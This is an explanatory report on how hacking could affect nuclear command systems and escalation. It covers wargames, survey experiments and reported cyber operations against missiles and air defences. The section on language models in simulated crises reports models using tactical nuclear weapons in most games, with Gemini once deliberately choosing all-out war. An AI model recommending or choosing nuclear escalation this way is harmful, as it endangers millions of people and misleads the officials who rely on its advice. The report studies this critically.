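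Operators usually notice broken equipment and switch to a substitute, but false data can pass through a system that seems to be working normally. Software that compares many sensors can discard an odd reading from one of them, so tampering is a more serious danger at the processing centre, where the readings are combined. Staff who don't understand how the software reaches its conclusions may miss the tampering, or notice it and stop trusting even the accurate data. In a crisis, with weapons on alert and lower commanders perhaps already authorised to fire, such confusion could lead to an accidental launch.

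Acton reaches a similar conclusion. Stuxnet showed reassuring readings to operators at the Iranian plant while it damaged their centrifuges. A state that knows this can happen may suspect an attack even when it has no sign of one, or may blame hackers for a failure caused by a worn-out part. Operators have another reason to blame hackers if they would otherwise be held responsible for the failure.

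The American warning system has taken in false data by accident before. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a computer at Cheyenne Mountain, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), officials discovered the mistake when they looked at raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm in 1980. After these incidents the Pentagon issued guidance on using two independent sources.

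The 1979 case supports Schneider's view that false data can get far into a warning system, since nuclear forces went on heightened alert. It also shows that a separate source can expose the error. Unlike a training tape, a hacker would try to corrupt that source too, but this would require a second break-in. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. She also said in the podcast that the empirical evidence, including her wargames, points to deliberate escalation, which fits poorly with ranking accidents from false data first.

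### Acton's entanglement argument

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for attacks on entangled equipment that are meant to weaken only the other side's conventional forces.

Acton gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, have become better at attacking command systems. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on equipment that serves both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) agree about the plans and conclude that nuclear command systems would be threatened from the early days of a war between the great powers.

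In a war with NATO, Russia could hack the radar station at Fylingdales in northern England to make Russian conventional missiles harder to intercept. Fylingdales watches for missiles heading towards Britain and North America, and Acton thinks it is the only large American early-warning radar likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional ballistic missiles. Officials in Washington would see that they had lost part of their warning of a nuclear attack, and might conclude that Russia was weakening American missile defences before using nuclear weapons.

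Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Unlike the pre-emption described by Gartzke and Lindsay, it does not require the victim to fear losing its arsenal. Even knowing that American submarines could still retaliate, US officials might issue nuclear threats or raise the alert level if they believed a nuclear attack was coming, which could convince Russia that the United States was about to strike. American policy in 2018 also left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems.

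With China, the greater danger is probably that it will fear being disarmed. Acton thinks China may move towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, at least in a crisis. If it does, an American attack on a Chinese early-warning radar could make Beijing think it had to fire its missiles or lose them.

Malware meant for a conventional network could also spread to a nuclear system and threaten it by mistake. The victim of a hack may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it found that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

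One remedy is to keep nuclear and conventional systems separate. During the Cold War, Schneider says, everyone knew that America's warning satellites served a nuclear purpose, so an attack on them would clearly have been escalatory. But separate systems cost more, and shared sensors provide more ways to check a warning. Governments often share systems. Hays reports that the United States uses its protected AEHF communication satellites, which are certified for nuclear orders, mainly for conventional messages.

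A cheaper remedy, which Acton considers the most practical, is for officials on both sides to understand that such an attack may have a conventional purpose. This would help in the Fylingdales example, but a state preparing a nuclear strike would also want its opponent to believe that the radar had been attacked for conventional reasons. The case for separate systems is therefore stronger than the budget argument implies.

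### Known weaknesses in American systems

On 23 October 2010, a launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported the Air Force's explanation that a control centre had transmitted out of turn and garbled the messages. Security teams then spent several hours inspecting all 50 silos. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s.

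Accounts differ on how serious the missile outage was. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. Blair wrote that the crews could not have launched them on the president's order or detected someone else's attempt to launch them. Both statements may be true, because a launch control aircraft could have taken over from the underground crews. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials found no sign of hacking but thought the outage serious enough to notify President Obama.

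The incident shows the risk of sharing equipment, because one small part cut off 50 missiles at once. But the crews noticed the failure immediately and fixed it within the hour, and it affected only a ninth of the country's land-based missiles.

Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses, which found one that Blair considered worse. The findings are classified, but officials told Blair that the silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that nobody had yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the arsenal.

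*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a broader study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that in tests from 2012 to 2017, testers posing as hackers took control of major weapons under development relatively easily and mostly undetected. The testers found easily guessed passwords and known but unfixed flaws, and the GAO warned that the tests were too limited to reveal the full scale of the problem, as Newser noted. Military officials nonetheless often believed that their weapons were secure, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

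The audit covered weapons in general, so it provides little direct evidence about nuclear command systems, which are probably among the best protected networks. It is also eight years old, and the Pentagon had already begun to improve its testing. Still, the gap between what officials believed and what testers found matters for nuclear systems, because a government that overrates its security will not look hard for intruders.

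Many American nuclear command systems date from the Cold War and use analogue technology, which is immune to some modern hacking methods. The Pentagon is replacing it with digital equipment. Its projects include a new ground system for missile-warning data, aircraft to succeed the E-4B under a $13 billion contract, and communication satellites to replace AEHF by the 2030s. Hays expects the new systems to be faster and more resilient, but sees added risk where old and new equipment meet. For example, an attacker who cannot easily hack an old radio or a well-defended new computer may get in through the device that connects them.

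The United States is launching larger numbers of cheaper warning satellites. They are harder to destroy as a group, but not all of them have passed the strict certification that older satellites went through, which is meant to ensure that a satellite never misleads the nuclear command system. Hays asks how much weight officials should give to a warning from the new satellites. If officials discount these warnings, the extra satellites add less protection than one would expect from their number.

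### Disabling a whole missile force

Spoiling a missile test, as the United States reportedly tried to do in North Korea, is much easier than disabling an arsenal. A saboteur with a 30 per cent chance of ruining each test could cause repeated failures over a series of tests, and the victim might blame its own engineers. A failed attempt carries little risk for the saboteur, since a test missile has no nuclear warhead.

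An attacker trying to disarm a state before a nuclear war has to disable almost every missile. Suppose the state has 50 missiles and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and on average five would still work. Even if the chance for each missile were 99 per cent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. But if all 50 share a hidden flaw, so that the attack disables either all of them or none, the chance of complete success is 90 per cent. Diverse designs therefore protect an arsenal, and access to the supply chain is very useful to an attacker because it could allow the same flaw to be planted in many missiles.

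A cyberattack on missiles would also be hard to time. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* notes that an attacker would almost certainly have to get inside the missile systems in advance. The access would then have to last until war broke out, whenever that was, and work on every type of missile at about the same moment. AI agents might find flaws faster, but the attacker would still have to get code onto the missiles beforehand.

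Acton quotes three Russian experts who argued that Russia's strategic command systems are so isolated from the internet and well protected that hackers probably can't get in, though they thought the radio links to satellites were more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Acton doubts that isolation can be complete, because malware can reach an isolated network through infected equipment, and aircraft that carry both nuclear and conventional weapons connect nuclear networks to conventional ones. The internet connections that Blair described at American silos suggest that governments do not always know how isolated their systems are.

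Acton calls a permanent cyber "kill switch" fanciful, because a state with enough time could find another way to launch, perhaps without electronics. He thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button". Since nuclear states probably have several overlapping command systems, the pause would last longer for some weapons than for others.

A pause could still help an attacker that was also firing missiles. It would give the attacker more time to destroy weapons on the ground, and missile defences could handle a ragged retaliation more easily. But the attacker would have to launch its strike before learning whether the pause had worked, and any simulation it ran beforehand would be only as reliable as its intelligence about the target.

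An attacker that understood these odds should not rely on hacking to escape retaliation. But Acton thinks a state that has already spent heavily on weapons for destroying its rival's arsenal will probably buy cyber tools too, and may judge the odds differently. Its rival may also judge them differently. Two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that hackers might get into their country's nuclear command system.

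## Wargames, survey experiments and simulated crises

Whether hackers make nuclear war more likely depends partly on how leaders judge their chances, and nobody has watched leaders make that judgement in a real crisis. Researchers have therefore put people, and more recently AI language models, into invented crises and compared what they do when one detail changes. Some people played wargames, and others took part in survey experiments, in which they read slightly different versions of a short story and answered the same questions.

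A single wargame is weak evidence of cause and effect. The American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, but with different players it might have ended differently. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits it with helping to move US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. Rautenbach argues for simpler games that researchers can repeat dozens or even hundreds of times, changing one feature and holding the rest constant.

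### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports a repeatable game of this kind. Schneider and colleagues ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six players divided up roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser, and worked through two scenarios in about three hours. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose its actions from a list of sixteen. The players then answered a survey about their reasons. Teams had no opponent and were not told the results of their decisions, so every team faced the same situation.

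The players governed "Our State", which matched its neighbour "Other State" in military and economic strength. Both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, then declared the region its own and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State had invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players read in their briefing that it was considering using them first.

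Each team also received two cards. One said whether the team had an exploit in Other State's nuclear command system, and the other said whether Other State had one in the team's own. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four conditions: an exploit only, a vulnerability only, both, or neither. The exploit card described "a high probability of success" in cutting off the rival's ability to launch, for an unknown length of time. It also said that the attack would be fairly covert and that the access might not last. The vulnerability card used nearly the same wording and said that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

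Schneider and colleagues made the exploit much stronger than a real one would probably be. If even this exploit had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker ones would not matter either. But an effect found in the game may not carry over to a real attack, which Acton thinks could at best temporarily disable some of a rival's weapons.

### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and many said they wanted to return to the status quo. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of teams chose air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert. Only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had an exploit.

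| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Nuclear use, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert in the second scenario. The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

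The percentages for nuclear use describe very few teams. If the teams divided evenly, there were about 28 in each condition, so 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent is about three. About nine teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons and none without one did, a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. But the difference between six teams and three could easily be luck, so the game does not establish that an exploit is more dangerous when its owner feels safe from attack. The gap in first-scenario alerts is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five.

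About 71 per cent of the players were American, 73 per cent were men, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Only 15 per cent described themselves as experts on cyber matters and 16 per cent as experts on nuclear ones. Some of these experts also used the exploit, but Schneider and colleagues left a detailed comparison of experts and others to later research. About 59 per cent of players had a particular country in mind as they played. Their examples ranged from Pakistan to Venezuela, so no single rivalry seems to have driven the results.

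### Confidence in the exploit

Schneider and colleagues concluded that confidence in an exploit was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. The teams' written plans support this. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign against the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on the command system. Nineteen of the 39 combined it with other attacks. For example, one team with an exploit planned to hack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force Other State to surrender. None of the four teams that planned a campaign without a cyberattack on the command system had received an exploit.

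This fits the worry that governments will be tempted to act early when they have an advantage that will soon expire. Because the game had only one side, it could not test Gartzke and Lindsay's claim about two governments misjudging each other.

The results are stronger evidence that teams were confident in the exploit than that they were overconfident. The card said the exploit would probably work and the game never revealed whether it did, so teams that relied on it were only believing what the organisers had told them. Schneider and colleagues point out that players took the vulnerability less seriously, even though the two cards used similar language. Many vulnerable teams, for instance, planned to patch the flaw although nobody had told them where it was. But the exploit card described the team's own tool, while the vulnerability card passed on an intelligence report of what the rival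 thought about its tool, so a careful reader might reasonably trust the second card less.

The teams that invented an exploit are more convincing evidence. A little over 30 per cent of the teams that were not given one still included a cyberattack on the rival's command system in their second-scenario plans, and many made it central. Their briefing materials gave no details of any such weapon.

A real leader would probably hear an estimate from the agency that built the exploit, perhaps along with doubts from other agencies. As in the earlier example of states A and B, the teams might have been more careful if their card had shown 50 per cent, but the game did not include that version.

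### Do people see cyberattacks as milder?

Many players said they chose the exploit because it seemed less escalatory than the alternatives. They thought Other State might not notice the attack or might not be able to prove who was behind it.

Survey experiments suggest that the public also reacts less strongly to hacking than to bombing. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, and described the results on the politics website Good Authority. Some people read about a cyberattack, others about an air strike or a nuclear attack. The harm ranged from financial losses to large numbers of deaths.

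When an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes in response if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. Support therefore depended on the weapon as well as the number of deaths. Kreps and Schneider also concluded that Americans would regard nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive.

*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) found that in many cases respondents would not endorse even a digital counterattack after a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike, as Marks (2019) reported in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*. The researchers concluded that a government will struggle to deter hackers by threatening overwhelming punishment, because the public does not seem willing to escalate.

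It is less clear why people make this distinction. Kreps and Schneider suggested that Americans could not imagine a cyberattack with thousands of victims, since none had happened. They also thought that the delay before anyone died, the lack of visible violence and doubts about who was responsible might reduce people's anger. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological responses, which counts against the idea that hacking frightens people less. There is more support for the idea that doubt about who was responsible matters. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that support for retaliation fell as the attacker's identity became less certain, although the effect also depended on who the suspect was and on the respondent's political party.

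These surveys give limited comfort about nuclear command systems. After a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands, 42 per cent supported air strikes, which is still a large share. The questions were also about attacks on civilian infrastructure. A cyberattack on a command system might kill nobody, yet a government could see it as the first step in a nuclear strike. The officials deciding how to respond would know about it long before the public, if the public ever found out.

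### Restraint, delegation and automation

In the wargame, no team cited fear for its own command system in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would launch. This broadly fits the view of theorists who expect doubt to make leaders careful.

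Vulnerability also discouraged hacking, but only in the milder crisis. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it. Among teams that were also vulnerable, about half that share did. In the second scenario, the vulnerable teams used their exploit slightly more often than the others. One team said it had to assume the enemy was already in its command system, and that it would hack back to buy time. This is consistent with the distinction Healey and Jervis draw between calm periods and severe crises.

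The players' restraint is weaker evidence of how a frightened government would act than of how thoughtful people act in a seminar room. Nobody's family was in danger, and the scenario stopped before any missile arrived. Players also made decisions as a group, and one reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. The game may therefore understate the danger from a panicked or reckless president who can order a launch alone.

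Some teams protected their ability to retaliate by giving up some control over it. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State it had done this. A team with only a vulnerability wanted to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* quotes plans like these but doesn't give the rates of predelegation and automation in each condition, so it is unclear how much more common they were among vulnerable teams.

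Two governments could badly misunderstand each other over a cyberattack. Players with an exploit often used it because they thought it would not escalate the crisis much, but at least one team was prepared to answer that kind of attack with nuclear weapons. If the two had played against each other, an attack that one side considered mild could have started a nuclear war.

### Automated nuclear threats

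The teams that announced automatic or delegated retaliation hoped it would deter their rival. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how people respond to such a threat. Its theory draws on the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would bring retaliation. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer unless someone programmed it to take that into account, so a leader who hands the decision to a computer may be easier to believe.

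The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

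Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

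The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Of those who read about the system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent of the other group. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent of people in the two groups supported using force.

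The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 members of the public and dropped the explicit statement that a computer would decide. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In the third study, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. They were about 9 points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases and did not think an accident was more likely with a computer in charge.

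Oddly, the automated threat influenced the politicians without seeming more credible to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their credibility estimate for the computer, which nobody can bargain with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for giving in to a machine. Some MPs may also have guessed the researchers' aim because they saw both versions, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this is rarely a serious problem.

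Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later summarised the work for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first study clearly shows both effects. The second shows greater credibility, and the results from the MPs show greater willingness to back down. The studies therefore provide real but patchy evidence that automated threats work.

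Respondents in the experiment also had more certainty than a government would have. A state can claim to have automated its missiles without doing so, and its rivals may never find out. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this doubt would probably weaken the threat, but they expect even a fairly small chance that the system is real to have some influence.

They do not recommend building a fully automated system. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. A fully automated system would have had nobody in his position, and hackers could make the problem worse by feeding the system false data.

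### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Governments are exploring language models for intelligence analysis and planning. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options those humans see. Two studies from 2026 put language models in the position of a national leader or adviser. The studies are evidence about how the models behave in these roles, but they do not show what a human leader would do.

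Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven kinds of crisis, such as a contest over resources or a threat to the regime's survival. On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

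The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

Counting both sides of the one game it played against itself, each model appeared 14 times.

| Share of each model's appearances | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
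|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the last column represents two cases, both caused by accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation turned each into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

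In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight and won six. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. If deadlines do have this effect, it may be relevant to cyber exploits, because a rival could patch the vulnerability at any moment, which also creates a kind of deadline. Payne did not test this.

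No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The opponent reduced its level of escalation after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. The British respondents were more easily frightened, though many were also willing to call Putin's bluff.

The instructions explain some of this behaviour. Payne gave the leaders personalities in his prompts, describing one as unpredictable, and in some scenarios told them that the opportunity might not come again. The models repeated such phrases when they explained their choices. A model told to play a bold leader in a contest with a winner and a loser will probably take more risks than one asked for sensible advice.

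### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI models advise in 151 scenarios written by a team from CSIS and the American company Scale AI. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and how to stop other states from building them. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

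The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. They gave every prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

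On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time to North Korea and 10 per cent of the time to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do have policies of threatening early nuclear use. The added sentences had less effect than the identity of the state. Their largest effect was on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which recommended nuclear options 8.3 points more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike.

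The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials who asked the same question could therefore get quite different advice.

GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the difference arises because Payne's games gave the model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest probably arises because Payne's models could choose from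 several limited kinds of nuclear strike and faced an opponent that kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues offered one nuclear option in a single decision.

A restrained answer to one question is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a long crisis. The benchmark also left out some sensible options, such as negotiating with conditions attached. When the researchers let the models reject all the listed answers to a sample of escalation prompts, the models did so 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine options or add conditions.

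### People, models and the choice of method

Neither study has human players to compare with the models. Payne cites an earlier simulation of a US-China crisis by Lamparth and colleagues, which found the models more aggressive than national security experts. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues allows a rough comparison, though its scenarios were different. Only 9 per cent of its human teams used nuclear weapons, even though an enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Those teams made only one decision, however, and might have become more aggressive over 16 turns against an opponent that hit back.

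People and models also differed in how they responded to the fear of being struck first. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario built around that fear, while the human teams that feared for their command systems mostly became more careful. The human result is the better guide to what a government would do, but it comes from one game with one kind of scenario.

Surveys and wargames can give different answers to the same question. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both to test whether having nuclear weapons with special effects, such as a low explosive yield, makes escalation more likely. It did in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. One possible reason is that wargame players pay more attention. When Schneider and colleagues checked whether people had understood their scenario, 97.5 per cent of wargame players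 answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of survey respondents who read the same material.

The experiments by Kreps and Schneider and by Schwartz and Horowitz were surveys, so a group of officials arguing for several hours might react less strongly than the respondents did. That would matter most for the automated threats, because their effect shrank when the wording became less dramatic.

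None of these experiments set two human teams against each other. Schneider and colleagues have finished collecting data, but the Hoover Institution has published the game's briefings, cards and surveys for others to use. A researcher could add a second team or replace "a high probability of success" with a number.

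## Cyber operations against missiles and air defences, 2014 to 2026

Real operations offer a rough test of whether wargame players were right to be so confident in their exploits. Since 2014 the United States has reportedly used cyber and electronic means against North Korean missile tests, Iranian launchers, and Iranian and Venezuelan air defences. Most of the public evidence comes from American officials, often anonymous, who have reasons to present the results favourably.

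The operations differ in who chooses when they take effect. Sabotage planted long in advance, such as a faulty part in a missile's supply chain, takes effect whenever the victim uses the equipment. An attacker that blinds radars just before its own aircraft arrive picks the time and needs the effect only briefly. Stopping a missile that an opponent is about to fire is harder, because the opponent picks the time and the attacker must be ready every day until then. The phrase "left of launch" covers both planted sabotage and last-minute interference, which has confused the debate over whether such operations are a good idea.

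### North Korean missile tests, 2014 to 2017

After North Korea's nuclear test in 2013, President Obama told the Pentagon to step up "cyber and electronic strikes" on the country's missiles, hoping to wreck test launches in their first seconds. The American military news site Task & Purpose reported this, citing a New York Times investigation of March 2017. The alternative was to shoot missiles down in flight, but interceptors in Alaska and California had failed 56 per cent of their tests under near-perfect conditions, according to *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*, The Irish Times' republication of the investigation.

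North Korea's missiles then began to fail often. In 2016, seven of eight tests failed for the Musudan, a missile with enough range to reach the American base on Guam. A follow-up article, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, put the usual failure rate for development flights at 5 to 10 per cent. It also pointed out that North Korea had made reliable missiles for decades and that countries normally improve with practice.

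Seven or more failures in eight tests would happen by chance less than once in a million tries if the Musudan's failure rate without sabotage were 10 per cent, but about one time in four if it were 70 per cent. The 10 per cent rate may be too low for a new missile from a poor country, so the test record is not enough to establish why the missile was unreliable. According to the same article, even Cyber Command and the NSA found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused any particular failure, because the evidence blew up and fell into the sea.

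In *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017), the rocket engineer Markus Schiller and his co-author Peter Hayes thought hacking was an improbable cause of North Korea's failed missile tests. The missile would need a guidance computer that runs software, and the hacker would have to know which software it was and how it worked, then insert code before launch without anyone noticing. North Korea's Scud and Nodong missiles don't meet the first condition, because their guidance is mechanical, like that of the German V-2. The Musudan probably derives from a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s, so its guidance may be mechanical too. North Korea had also known since 2011, from press reports about Stuxnet, what the United States could do.

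The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, gave a simpler explanation for North Korea's failed missile tests than US sabotage. The country was developing many new designs at once, and new designs often fail. Many of its new solid-fuel missiles were working well.

These are good arguments against hacked guidance software, but a saboteur could target other things, such as valves, without hacking any software. John Schilling, another specialist on North Korean missiles, saw no sign of hacking but thought that the parts and supplies North Korea imports would be an easier target. In Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile*, Michael Sulmeyer, then at Harvard, said that nobody clicks "hack" seconds before a launch, but that a long series of activities, some of them electronic, could have led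 to a failure. So American sabotage may have contributed to some of the failures, but nobody has shown publicly that it did, and hacking the missiles' own computers looks like the least probable method.

The sabotage programme had effects even if it never broke a missile. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a search for spies after the last Musudan failure, and Schiller and Hayes wondered whether someone had leaked the sabotage story partly to cause that kind of paranoia. But the missile programme carried on, and in July 2017 North Korea tested two missiles that could reach the US mainland (Hanham and Ji, 2017, *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next*). If sabotage delayed North Korea, it did not stop it from developing missiles with that range.

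### Iranian launchers, June 2019

In June 2019, after calling off air strikes over the downing of an American drone, President Trump approved a cyber attack on usable Iranian weapons. Three US officials told the Associated Press that it had disabled the computers controlling Iran's rocket and missile launchers, according to Truthdig's *After Drone Shootdown, U.S. Struck Iranian Computers*. DW's *US struck Iranian military computers* (2019) reports that the attack also targeted a spy network. Officials called it "very" effective and said that nobody died. It had taken weeks or months to prepare, according to MIT Technology Review's *The US has launched a cyber attack against Iran's weapons systems* (2019).

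Iran denied that the operation had worked. Its communications minister said on 24 June that the Americans "try hard" but had not yet succeeded, according to Crisis Group. There is no independent public evidence either way, and no official has said how long the launchers were out of action. Iran fired no missiles at American forces in the following days, but nobody has shown that it was about to.

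The preparation probably required physical access or access through a supplier. Prerana Joshi's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, *Control, Alt, Influence*, cites a judgement that outsiders could reach such launch systems only in those ways. Washington therefore obtained access well in advance and chose when to use it. The operation is the closest public case to a left-of-launch attack on missiles ready for use, although no launch was known to be under way.

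### Iranian air defences, June 2025

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Several anonymous officials later told Martin Matishak of The Record that Cyber Command had disrupted a separate military system connected to the sites, and that this had helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the aircraft (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, 2026).

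Breaking into a fortified site would have been difficult, so the operators looked for an easier point elsewhere on the network. Using NSA intelligence, they attacked what the military calls an "aim point", which can be a router, a server or another device that the system relies on. The officials would not say which device it was. One said going "upstream" like this can be extraordinarily hard against a country such as Iran. The account fits Schneider's analysis of networks, in which a few shared hubs matter much more than the many things attached to them.

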